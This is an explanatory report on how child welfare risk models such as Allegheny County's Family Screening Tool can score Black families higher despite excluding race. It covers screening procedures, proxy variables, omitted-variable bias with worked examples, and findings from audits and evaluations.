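# Racial disparities from child welfare risk models that exclude race

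## How do child welfare agencies use risk scores, and how large are the racial gaps?

In the United States, state and county child welfare agencies respond to suspected child abuse and neglect. Their staff take reports from the public, visit homes, arrange services for families and, in the worst cases, ask a court to place a child in foster care. Since 2016, some agencies have also used predictive risk models. These are statistical formulas that use existing government records about a family to score the chance of a later event, most often a child's removal from home. Workers consult the score when they decide how to handle a report.

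Most child welfare risk models exclude race, yet they can still give Black families higher scores than white families. Black families were over-represented in the child welfare system before any agency used a model, so higher scores could reflect real differences in risk, past bias in the records, or both, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Most of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. In August 2016, the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the first model of its kind at an American child abuse hotline.

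### From a phone call to foster care

In child welfare, a referral is a report of suspected abuse or neglect at the moment an agency receives it, before anyone has decided whether to investigate. The term does not mean the result of an assessment or a model's recommendation. If a teacher in Pittsburgh notices that a pupil keeps arriving hungry and in dirty clothes, she can call ChildLine, Pennsylvania's statewide hotline, or the county's own line, and either call becomes a referral. One referral usually names several people. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of the county's technical and ethical documents on the AFST, lists the alleged victim, the parents, the alleged perpetrator, other children in the home and sometimes other adults who live at the address.

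State staff then put the referral on one of two tracks. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect go to Child Protective Services (CPS). An investigation of these must begin within 24 hours, and the county has no discretion. Nearly everything else, mostly less severe neglect, goes to General Protective Services (GPS). For these referrals, the county's hotline worker, known as a screener, and a supervisor decide whether to screen the referral in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one). They can also first order a field screen, a preliminary check on the child's safety. CPS allegations made up 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015, so the county has discretion over most reports.

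Neglect referrals cover a wide range of allegations. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied 79,725 neglect referrals that the county received between January 2010 and September 2019. About 29 percent alleged inadequate physical care, 22 percent a caregiver's substance abuse, and 11 percent inadequate housing or none. About 13 percent came from schools and a similar share from anonymous callers. Screeners sent 44 percent of the referrals for investigation. The county's own figure for 2010 to 2016 is 48 percent, but the samples differ because Rittenhouse and colleagues excluded families who already had an open case. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also led the design of the AFST, which is relevant when judging their evaluations.

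If the screener forwards the teacher's referral, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to relatives and others who know the child, and may collect medical records. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which keeps the family involved with the agency through monitoring by a social worker or through services that may be voluntary or compulsory. Removing a child requires a court order, which a court will grant if there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety. A child can be removed during the investigation or after a case has opened.

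In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, only 5.4 percent of neglect referrals led to the removal of at least one child from home within three months. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that 13 percent of children whose referrals staff screened in between 2010 and 2014 were removed within two years, compared with 5 percent of those whose referrals they screened out. Of the screened-out children, 53 percent were referred again within two years.

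### How the Allegheny tool works

Before the county had a model, hotline screeners could already look up anyone named in a referral in its Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail, behavioral health services and other agencies. But they had no guidance on how to weigh what they found. The county could not tell whether a screener had checked the records, and screeners never learned what happened to families after a referral was accepted or rejected. A father's recent arrest might count heavily in one decision and be missed in another. The county said it commissioned a model to make the use of these records quicker and more consistent, while leaving the decision with staff.

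For each child living in the alleged victim's home, the AFST estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. Court-ordered removal is the model's target, the recorded event it learns to predict. Removal is a decision by an agency and a court, so it is an imperfect measure of harm to a child, and the choice of target is among the tool's most disputed features.

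Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019) built the second version of the tool using 45,801 records of children whose referrals the county had investigated. Each record had 451 pieces of information, including the family's past referrals, jail and juvenile probation records, and details from birth records. They fitted the model on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest. They used LASSO regression, which gives each piece of information a weight and drops those that add little, leaving 126. The software then ranks children by their predicted probability of removal and divides the ranking into 20 equal bands, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5 percent of referred children. Because the score is a rank, a 20 does not mean that removal is certain or even likely.

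The screener sees one number per referral, the highest among the children in the home. Two default rules sit on top of it:

| Rule | When it applies | What happens | Share of referrals (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score above 17, and at least one child aged 16 or under | The default is to investigate; a supervisor can override it with a written justification | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score below 11, and every child aged 12 or over | The default is to screen out; staff can screen in without a supervisor's approval | 4% |
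| Neither | All other referrals | The screener sees the score and decides freely | 72% |

When either protocol applies, the screener sees a notice instead of a numerical score. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of the children in the ranking, but the high-risk protocol applied to 24 percent of referrals. This is probably because the protocol uses the highest score in the household, so one high-scoring child is enough to trigger it.

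The software also scores abuse referrals, but those scores have no effect because the law requires an investigation anyway. Investigators, caseworkers, parents and parents' lawyers do not see the scores. The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) describes one instance in which a judge demanded to know a family's score and the county resisted.

The county has revised the model several times.

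- August 2016 to November 2018: Version 1. It combined two models, one for removal and one for the chance of a new referral after a screen-out, and showed the higher score.
- Late 2018: Version 2. The developers kept only removal as the target. They added birth records and the allegations themselves, and took out public benefits data and most of the behavioral health fields.
- January 2019: a revision of the LASSO model, after a change in the data available to it.
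- July 2019: Version 3, which Rittenhouse and colleagues still described in 2026 as the most recent.

Race is not an input. The county tested models with and without it before launch and left it out.

Developers usually measure how well the scores rank children with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children, a small difference whose margins of error just overlap. They also acknowledged that the 0.77 to 0.78 they had first published for Version 1 was too high, because they had split some sibling groups between the training and test data. An AUC in the mid-0.70s means the scores rank children better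 than chance but still put the wrong child first in about a quarter of such pairs.

### Who else uses such scores

Allegheny County's web page on its model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the model as currently in use. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a paper from an advocacy group that favors these tools, lists other places that use them: Northampton County in Pennsylvania; Douglas, Arapahoe and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and the state of Idaho. New York City was also using one as of May 2025, when The Markup published *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*. Illinois dropped its tool, and California abandoned a proposal for a statewide one. Oregon launched a statewide screening tool in 2018 but stopped using it in 2022. The state's human services department had modeled it on Allegheny's and added a statistical correction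 for historical bias.

These agencies do not all use scores at the same point. Douglas County's tool works much like Allegheny's, producing a score from 1 to 20 at the hotline. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* reports that the county introduced it in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial. The case for adopting it rested on the developers' scoring of old referrals. The Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) reports that staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children and screened in many of the lowest-scoring. This supports adopting the tool only if one already trusts its scores more than the screeners' reasons.

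Los Angeles County scores families only after the hotline has decided to investigate. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hotline received about 50,000 calls in 2025 and staff screened in roughly 30,000. If a referral scores in the top tenth and involves a child aged 10 or younger, the investigation gets closer supervision. The county started with three offices in 2021 and added the last one in June 2026. Of the children the model would have placed in the top tenth, 57 percent entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the rest. The model's AUC is 0.83. Its developers say this means the model classifies 83 percent of cases correctly, which is a common misreading. AUC measures how often the model gives a higher score to a child who had the predicted outcome than to a child who did not.

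Since July 2025, three Los Angeles offices have also used low scores, together with other criteria, to identify referrals that staff might close without a full investigation. Over five months, 378 of 2,005 investigations qualified for this review. Staff in all three offices told interviewers that the tool sometimes flagged neglect referrals that clearly needed an investigation, based on the caller's account. These families typically scored low because the model is built mostly on administrative records and they had little history on file.

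New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) built its own model and has used it since 2018 to choose which open investigations senior specialists should review. They can review only 200 or 300 a month. The model predicts severe injury to a child, which is closer than removal to the harm an agency wants to prevent, but also much rarer. In an internal audit obtained by The Markup, the agency concedes that predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct." A high score in Pittsburgh brings a family an investigation it might otherwise have avoided, while in Los Angeles or New York it brings more scrutiny to a family already under investigation.

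Only a minority of agencies use predictive models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal office that funds much of the system, reports that most American agencies rely on checklists that staff fill in by hand, and urges them to adopt predictive models. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation will each get about $600,000 for three-year pilots, which are planned to start on September 30, 2026. Only some of the pilots will score hotline calls, while others concern foster placements or paperwork.

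### How large the gaps are

A disparity is a difference between racial groups in the rate of some outcome, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone has acted unfairly.

In Allegheny County, the largest racial disparity appears at the initial referral, before any county employee has made a decision. Black residents make up 13.5 percent of the population, but about half of all referrals involve a Black child. The comparison is rough because Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as Black if any child on it is Black, and the population figure covers residents of all ages. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a ratio of nearly four to one, though, and the developers call the initial referral the most racially disproportionate step in the pathway.

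Screening then added to the disparity. Before the AFST, neglect referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving white children, at a time when staff screened in a little under half of all neglect referrals. Figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that Black children were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to be removed within three months, a large gap compared with the overall removal rate of 5.4 percent. Neither gap is adjusted for the children's circumstances.

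Nationally, Black children are 88 percent more likely than white children to be investigated and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by age 18, according to older research, published in 2014 and 2017, that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. They also report that in 2019, agencies found 13.8 of every 1,000 Black children to be victims of maltreatment, compared with 7.8 of every 1,000 white children. Because these findings are agency decisions, the gap reflects both what happened to children and how officials judged it. Disparities are much larger in some cities. In New York, according to The Markup, Black families are reported to the agency at seven times the rate of white families and are 13 times as likely to have a child removed.

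Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University analyzed the AFST's first scores, from August 2016 to May 2018. They calculated that among children reported for neglect, the scores flagged 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for a "mandatory" investigation, the county's name at the time for its high-score default. When the Associated Press reported the percentages, the county did not dispute them but objected that the data were old. The researchers reran the analysis on newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, called the analysis hypothetical because staff can override the score and often do.

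## How can a model that never sees race score Black and white families differently?

The AFST has no input for race, but some of the records it uses may be more common in one racial group than another. Any such difference is enough to produce a gap in scores. The gap can grow if race was also connected to past removals in a way the inputs do not explain, because a model fitted without race assigns part of that connection to the inputs associated with race.

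### One record in two groups

Imagine a model with a single input: whether anyone in the household has a past jail booking. Suppose 65 percent of referred Black households have one, compared with 40 percent of other referred households. Suppose too that the record means the same thing for everyone. With a booking, 12 percent of households have a child enter foster care within two years. Without one, 6 percent do, whatever the family's race. (These are made-up figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.)

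The model predicts 12 percent for households with a record and 6 percent for those without. The average prediction is 0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 6 = 9.9 percent for Black households and 0.40 × 12 + 0.60 × 6 = 8.4 percent for other households. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is the weight on the record (6 points) times the difference in how common records are (25 points). Two households with the same record get the same prediction, and the predictions are right on average for both groups, since the removal rates in this example are also 9.9 and 8.4 percent.

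However, agencies act on cutoffs, which can magnify a small difference in average risk. If the agency flags every household with a booking, it flags 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of the others. Black households' average risk is about 1.2 times as high, but they are about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged. The AFST's high-risk protocol also uses a cutoff, although its score draws on many records.

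Insurance researchers have studied the same problem, because insurers may be barred from using traits such as ethnicity to set prices. They call dropping the trait "fairness through unawareness". *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) argues that this does not in general prevent indirect discrimination, but it gives an exception similar to the jail example. In that exception, two permitted inputs are associated with the protected trait, but once the insurer has them, the trait adds nothing to the prediction, so dropping it changes no one's price.

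### What happens if race also predicts the outcome

Now suppose that, among households with the same jail record, removals were 3 percentage points more common in Black households. The removal rates for Black households are then 15 percent with a booking and 9 percent without, compared with 12 and 6 percent for other households. Statisticians would call this 3-point gap a direct effect of race, meaning only that the jail record does not account for it. The gap could come from caseworkers and judges who treated Black families more harshly, or from hardships that were more common in Black households but did not appear in the records, and a regression cannot separate the two.

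As a linear model, the relationship is:

Y = a + bX + cR

Y is the probability of removal. X is 1 for a household with a booking and 0 for one without, and R is 1 for a Black household and 0 for any other. In the example, a is 6, b is 6 and c is 3 percentage points. A developer who fits the model with both X and R will recover those values. If the developer deletes R and fits the model again, the weight on X changes from b to:

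b + cd

Here d is the slope from regressing R on X. When X is a single yes-or-no record, d is the Black share of households with a booking minus the Black share of households without one. If the sample has equal numbers of Black and other households, these shares are 61.9 and 36.8 percent, so d is about 0.25. The weight on a booking therefore rises from 6 points to about 6.75.

A model that excludes race can misestimate the effects of factors correlated with race, a problem economists call omitted variable bias. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, offered an early framework for addressing it in models used to set prices or determine eligibility. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) illustrates the bias with invented salary data, in which an employer adds 100 for each unit of education and deducts 500 for belonging to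 an ethnic minority. Because education and ethnicity are correlated, a regression that leaves out ethnicity misestimates the effect of education on salary.

The average predictions in the jail example are as follows.

| Case | Black households | Other households | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race has no direct effect | 9.9% | 8.4% | 1.5 points |
| Race adds 3 points, and the model includes race | 12.9% | 8.4% | 4.5 points |
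| Race adds 3 points, and the model omits race | 11.5% | 9.8% | 1.7 points |

Omitting race removes most but not all of the direct effect. A regression without R in effect replaces R with the best linear estimate of it from X, so the prediction becomes a + bX + c × (estimated R). That estimate is 0.619 for a household with a booking and 0.368 for one without, the same shares as above. It averages 0.531 across all Black households and 0.469 across the others. Multiplying the difference of 0.063 by the 3-point direct effect gives 0.19 points, which raises the gap from 1.5 to about 1.7 points.

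That 0.063 is the R-squared from regressing race on the inputs, meaning the share of the variation in race that the inputs account for. (The R in "R-squared" is a statistical convention and has nothing to do with the R for race.) The proof for one input is short. The slope d is the covariance of X and R divided by the variance of X. The gap in X between the groups is the same covariance divided by the variance of R. Multiply the two and the result is the squared covariance over the product of the variances, which is the definition of R-squared. So:

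predicted gap = b × (gap in X) + c × R-squared

With several inputs, the first term is the sum of each input's weight times the gap in that input. R-squared is the share of the direct effect that remains through proxies when race is omitted. Omitting race removes all of the direct effect if R-squared is 0 and none of it if R-squared is 1. With a jail record as the only proxy, about 6 percent of the direct effect remains.

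When a model excludes race, some of race's direct effect shifts to the inputs correlated with it, and a stronger correlation shifts more. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 50 Black and 50 white defendants and a model that predicts who will miss a court date. Eighty percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants have a criminal history. The weight on criminal history is 0.541 if the model includes race and 0.707 if it does not. The race-blind model gives an average predicted risk of 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.32 for white defendants. Criminal history explains about 25 percent of the variation in race (the R-squared), so about a quarter of race's direct effect shifts to criminal history. Even so, about 27 points of the 35-point gap come from the weight criminal history has when race is included,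 and only about 8 come from the increase in that weight when race is excluded.

### Why more inputs bring back more of the effect

Adding an input to a model can raise R-squared but cannot lower it in the data used to fit the model. How fast it rises depends on how much the inputs overlap. If a model uses ten records, each as unequal as the jail booking (65 percent against 40) and unrelated to the others within a racial group, R-squared is about 40 percent. With fifty such records it is about 77 percent, so omitting race removes less than a quarter of the direct effect.

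Real records overlap. If every pair of these records has a correlation of 0.3 within each group, ten of them give an R-squared of about 15 percent, and adding more never raises it above about 18 percent. So a few records of different kinds can reveal more about race than dozens of variations on one. For the first version of the AFST, the developers built more than 800 variables from several government systems, but many of them measured the same kind of history over different periods, such as the past 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. The removal model kept 71 of these variables.

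*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found that combinations of inputs formed stronger proxies for race than any single input did in a model trained on data about communities and crime. The input most closely associated with race scored 0.73 on the paper's scale of association, which runs from 0 to 1. Setting aside a single variable as acceptable made little difference, because the variables associated with it still formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

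Developers cannot easily solve the problem by deleting every input correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie studied 264,379 cases of Black and white men released before trial in New York City. They tested inputs similar to those in a widely used pretrial risk tool, including age, the current charge, past convictions and missed court dates. Every one was correlated with race, so removing all correlated inputs would have left a model with almost no inputs. Black defendants had previously missed an average of 1.9 court dates, compared with 0.9 for white defendants.

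The formula for the gap assumes a linear model, where race adds the same amount whatever else is true of a household, and weights set by ordinary regression. The first version of the AFST instead used probit regression, in which an input's effect on the probability depends on the values of the other inputs. The second used LASSO, which shrinks the weights. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) notes that LASSO weights can also be very unstable when two inputs are closely related, because the method may drop either one. A developer therefore cannot put the AFST's weights into the formula to compute exactly how much of race's effect returns.

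The same mechanism applies to nonlinear models. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the general case. A race-blind prediction is an average of the predictions for each racial group, weighted by the probability that a person with those inputs belongs to each group. For a household with a booking, this is 0.619 × 15 + 0.381 × 12, or about 13.9 percent. No one has to program the model to infer race, because averaging over people with the same records does so implicitly.

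### What makes a record a proxy for race

Critics and defenders of these models often disagree about what a "proxy for race" is. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds no agreed definition among courts, legal scholars or programmers, and argues that choosing one is a moral and political decision that statistics cannot settle. Testing for association alone does not help much, because *What is Proxy Discrimination?* points out that such a test may label either variable a proxy for the other, depending on where the auditor starts. A jail record is one proxy that can create a gap between Black and white families' scores in quite different ways.

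A booking record may predict harm and be more common in one group. If bookings mostly reflect violence at home, and police record that violence equally well for every family, then the gap of 9.9 to 8.4 percent reflects a real difference in danger to children. In that case, adding race to the model would change nothing, since race has no direct effect once the model has the record. Deleting the record would close the gap, but the agency would lose information about which children are in danger. Even if the prediction is accurate, one can still object to how the disparity arose, for instance because past discrimination helped cause the poverty behind the violence, or to what the agency does about it.

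A predictor correlated with race, such as jail bookings, may also have an inflated weight if race has a direct effect and the model omits it. The extra 0.75 points in the example reflect who tends to have bookings, not how well bookings predict removal within either group. The inflation also affects white families. A white household with a booking gets a prediction of 13.9 percent, although the removal rate for such households is 12 percent. A Black household without a booking gets 7.1 percent, although the rate for such households is 9 percent. Developers who have data on race can detect the inflation by fitting the model with and without race and comparing the weights. Some auditing and correction methods build on that comparison.

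Finally, the records may result from unequal treatment. Suppose 40 percent of households in both groups have a serious problem that raises the removal rate from 6 to 12 percent. Average risk is then 8.4 percent in both groups. Police book someone in each of these households. They also book someone in another 25 percent of Black households, for conduct that they overlook in the other households. Bookings are again at 65 and 40 percent, but the removal rate after a booking is now 9.7 percent for Black households and 12 percent for the others. A model that excludes race predicts 10.6 percent for every household with a booking. Its average prediction is therefore 9.0 percent for Black households and 7.8 percent for the others, even though the two groups face the same average risk.

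Checking predictions against removals separately for each group would expose that error only if removals were a fair measure of danger. Suppose caseworkers treat a booking as a reason for removal whether or not it reflects real violence. The removal rate after a booking could then be 12 percent in both groups, and the data would look the same as if bookings did reflect real violence. Neither adding race to the model nor checking its calibration would reveal the difference. Researchers would need evidence from outside the agency's records to find it.

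The same record can be a proxy in all of these ways at once. Yang and Dobbie accept that criminal history is very likely a strong predictor of reoffending, but warn that biased policing may be partly responsible for it. The AFST's developers wrote in their 2017 report that race would still be a factor in a model without it, because other inputs, such as criminal justice history, are highly correlated with race "due to potentially institutionalized racial bias".

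### What the county found when it tested race

Before launch, the county decided that the model could include race if this substantively improved its accuracy. The developers therefore fitted both of the first version's models with and without race. They also compared who would end up in the top group, for "mandatory" investigation, and in the low-risk group. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published these results:

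| Measure | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting removal | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| AUC for predicting a new referral | 0.731 | 0.715 |
| Share of child deaths and near-deaths that fell in the top group | 49% | 49% |
| Black children as a share of the top group | 56.3% | 51.4% |
| Black children as a share of the low-risk group | 15.0% | 19.3% |

Some of these maltreatment deaths and near-deaths happened before or around the time of the referral, so the 49 percent does not measure how many an investigation could have prevented. But the county's leaders gave these cases the highest priority. Since the two versions did equally well on them, the developers recommended that the county leave race out and keep monitoring racial disparities.

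The developers summarized disparities by dividing the Black share of the top group by the Black share of the low-risk group. This ratio was 3.76 with race in the model and 2.66 without it. It does not measure how much likelier Black children were to land in the top group than in the low-risk one, although the developers described it that way. Comparing the percentages of Black and other children placed in the top group is more direct. Black children made up 37.1 percent of the sample, and the top group contained 24 percent of referrals in the version without race. If the top group was the same size in the version with race, that model would have put about 36 percent of Black children and 17 percent of other children in it, compared with about 33 and 19 percent for the model without race. Omitting race thus reduced the gap from about 20 points to 15, leaving roughly three quarters of it.

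The remaining 15 points include both the part of race's direct effect that proxies recovered and any real differences in risk that the records capture. In the linear model, the gap is b × (gap in X) + c with race included, and b × (gap in X) + c × R-squared without it. The difference is c × (1 − R-squared), the part of the direct effect that proxies did not recover. So a comparison like the county's measures what omitting race removed, but not how much of the remaining gap came from inflated weights. To calculate that, the developers would also need the R-squared of race on the model's inputs, or the weights from both versions.

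The AUC figures are even less informative about the gap. AUC depends only on which child in a pair scores higher. Adding a fixed number of points for race cannot change the order of two children of the same race. If the children are of different races, extra points for being Black may put them in the right order when the Black child was removed and the white child was not, but may put them in the wrong order when only the white child was removed. These gains and losses largely cancel. In the jail example with a direct effect of race, including race raises the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.61, while the gap in average predicted risk grows from 1.7 to 4.5 points.

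A small change in AUC from including race does not show whether the other records act as proxies for it. Race may have had little connection to removals once the model had those records, or the records may have identified race so well that including it separately added little.

Another reason for caution about the county's comparison is that the two removal models were tested on slightly different sets of children, with validation samples of 13,201 and 13,031 records. Among children who were not Black, the AUC was 0.769 with race and 0.806 without it. Removing race would not normally improve the ranking so much within a group where race varies little, so differences between the samples probably affected the results. The overall difference of 0.005 is well within the margins of error.

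### How leaving out race can make predicted risk too low

Medical researchers have run similar tests on outcomes that are less open to dispute than removals. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, removed race and ethnicity from a model of advanced breast cancer, using records from 931,186 women. The AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677, about the same change as in Allegheny County's removal model. Yet for Black women with annual mammograms, the new model predicted only 61 percent as many cancers as occurred, while for Asian women it predicted 28 percent too many. The share of Black women rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 58.5 to 24.1 percent. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found an AUC of 0.75 with or without race.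 But including race raised the false positive rate for Asian and Pacific Islander patients from 64.4 to 81.9 percent, so it did not improve every measure for every group.

The quality of a record can also differ by race, though the medical evidence points in the opposite direction from the police example. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied 77,836 adults, some of whom reported a family history of colorectal cancer. This history raised the odds of the disease by 74 percent among white participants but had no predictive value among Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less complete. The race-blind model gave family history the same weight for everyone and underestimated Black participants' risk. Omitting race can affect predictions for other diseases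 too. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* estimates that removing race from its model would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about 3 percentage points. This probably overstates the change, because the estimate comes from race's weight in the existing model, and other inputs would pick up part of the effect if the researchers refitted the model without race.

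These findings are compatible with Yang and Dobbie's conclusion that race-blind models put Black people at a disadvantage, because the two compare the model with different things. In Yang and Dobbie's example, 80 percent of Black defendants miss a court date, and the race-blind model predicts 67 percent. If race had no direct or indirect influence on the predictions, the average would be 64 percent. The race-blind prediction is therefore too low compared with recorded outcomes, but too high compared with a race-neutral prediction.

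Medical researchers have good reason to prefer recorded outcomes, because they want to predict the disease itself. The AFST predicts removal from the home, which is a less direct measure of harm. If Black children were removed more often than white children with similar records because they faced dangers the records missed, a model that excludes race will underestimate their danger. If they were removed more often because officials judged their families more harshly, the model's proxies for race will partly reproduce that harsher judgment in the scores of families the county has not yet investigated.

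## Which records and scoring rules raise Black families' scores?

Jail, juvenile probation and public benefits records are more common in referred Black households than in other referred households. The AFST has used each of these sources in at least one version. It also gives each household the score of its highest-scoring child, which can turn a modest racial gap in children's scores into a larger one in household scores. When auditors removed some of these records, neither the model's accuracy nor the racial gap changed much.

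### What the auditors received

Most of this evidence comes from *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Marissa Gerchick and eight co-authors published it in the proceedings of an academic conference in June 2023. The AFST's developers have a stake in these tools and the ACLU is a critic of them, but the auditors used the county's own data and model weights.

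The county provided anonymized records of children referred between 2010 and 2014. These were almost the same records the developers used for Version 2, with a few thousand added and a small number missing. The county had already marked about 70 percent of the investigated referrals as training data and the rest as test data. It also supplied the weights for Versions 1 and 2 and for the model in use in July 2021, along with three months of live data from early 2021.

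The auditors ran most of their tests on the July 2021 model, which they call Version 2.1. The developers built it the same way as Version 2, but with slightly different weights. But Rittenhouse and colleagues say the county had moved to Version 3 in July 2019, so the two groups may be numbering the updates differently. The auditors had the weights for what they call Version 3 but no training or live data for it, so they could not repeat the tests on that version. They believe several of the design choices they criticize carried over to it.

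The county was asked for comment on January 23 and February 22, 2023, but had given none when the paper came out. It had therefore neither confirmed nor disputed the paper's account of how the model works.

### Records that are more common in Black households

Some of the AFST's inputs, which the developers call "ever in" variables, record whether a person has ever appeared in a particular government system. A parent who spent one night in the Allegheny County Jail at 19 still has that record at 40, whatever the charge and even if she was never convicted. The ACLU calculated how many referred households had each kind of record. Like the county, it counted a household as Black if at least one person on the referral was Black.

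| "Ever in" record | Black households | Other households | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% | 18 points |
| Allegheny County Jail | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Public benefits (at least one program) | 97% | 80% | 17 points |

The earlier example of a single-input model used these jail shares. Only the removal rates in that example were invented.

The three records are about equally good clues to a family's race, even though juvenile probation has the largest racial disparity. A probation record is three times as common in Black households as in other households, while a benefits record is only 1.2 times as common. The ACLU also reports that 69 percent of households with a probation record are Black, which implies that Black households made up about 43 percent of the total. At that share, each of the three records alone accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation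 in race. The absence of a benefits record is the useful clue, because only 3 percent of Black households have none, compared with 20 percent of other households.

These percentages are high partly because a household is counted as having a jail record if even one person in it has one. Suppose every referral named three people, and each had a 30 percent chance of a jail record in Black households and a 16 percent chance in others. If the chances were independent, about 66 percent of Black households and 41 percent of the others would have at least one record, which is close to the real figures. The ACLU found that larger households were more likely to have these records, especially if they were Black.

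Not all of these records affect a child's score, though. The list Vaithianathan and colleagues published of variables that have weights in Version 2 includes lifetime jail history for the alleged perpetrator and the child being scored, but not for everyone else on the referral. An uncle's old booking could put a household among the 65 percent without changing the child's score. The list includes lifetime juvenile probation for more people, including parents.

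Black children named as alleged victims were also almost three times as likely as white ones to be or have been on juvenile probation. The great majority of households with any probation history fell in the high-risk group. The ACLU attributes the racial difference in probation records to biased policing and courts, but the prevalence figures alone cannot show how much of it comes from bias and how much from differences in conduct.

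HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, a short web summary of the project, lists race among the factors used to calculate the score, but Version 2's list of factors does not include it.

### Why public records miss families who pay privately

Two mothers in Pittsburgh with the same depression can have different records in the county's Data Warehouse. If one is on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and sees a therapist through a county program, the warehouse is likely to contain a behavioral health record for her. If the other sees a private therapist through her employer's insurance, it is likely to contain nothing. The model can give weight only to recorded treatment, so if someone reports both families, the first may get a higher score because the mother sought help through the county.

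*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how Allegheny's screeners responded to faulty scores, notes that the tool's inputs depend partly on past contact with public services, so relying on it could disadvantage people who asked the government for support. This is first a difference by income, and it becomes a racial difference because Black families in the county's data are more likely to have been eligible for public programs.

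The sources changed between the first two versions:

| Source | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioral health records | Yes, including diagnoses | Only whether a person had any service, and how recently |
| Public benefits records | Yes | No |
| Birth records | No | Yes |
| Allegations in the current referral | No | Yes |

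According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the developers dropped benefits data because it had changed over time and no longer matched the data they had used to build Version 1. They did not drop it to make the scores fairer. They also cut most of the behavioral health fields because agencies had changed how they classified diagnoses, but they planned to restore those fields. According to the ACLU, Version 3 uses diagnoses again, along with jail and probation records.

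The developers say they excluded the benefits data, but the ACLU says Versions 2 and 2.1 left out only some of it. Version 2's published list of variables includes none for eligibility for cash assistance, food assistance or Medicaid. The 97 and 80 percent figures therefore apply mainly to Version 1.

But Version 2 can still reflect poverty through other inputs. These include the mother's education and marital status, the poverty rate of the family's area, and whether Medicaid, private insurance or another source paid for the child's birth. Almost every child has a birth record, so these variables do not depend on whether a parent later sought help. A Medicaid-paid delivery still identifies many of the same families as a benefits record would.

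Changing the sources does not seem to have narrowed the racial gap much. The ACLU found that Version 2.1 would have flagged 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households, close to the shares the Carnegie Mellon researchers calculated for Version 1. The comparison is rough because those researchers counted children rather than households and used later referrals.

The ACLU found that only three behavioral health variables had any weight in Version 2.1: whether the child has a history in the database, whether the alleged perpetrator has one, and how many days have passed since a parent last used a service. The auditors compared people whose inputs were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's history. Those with the history scored zero to three points higher. A three-point increase can move a household from a score of 15, where the screener decides freely, to 18, where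 the high-risk protocol applies.

The ACLU does not break down the behavioral health records by race, so their effect on the racial gap is unclear. Black families may have more of these records because they are more likely to rely on public insurance. They may also have fewer than their needs would predict, if they find it harder to get treatment.

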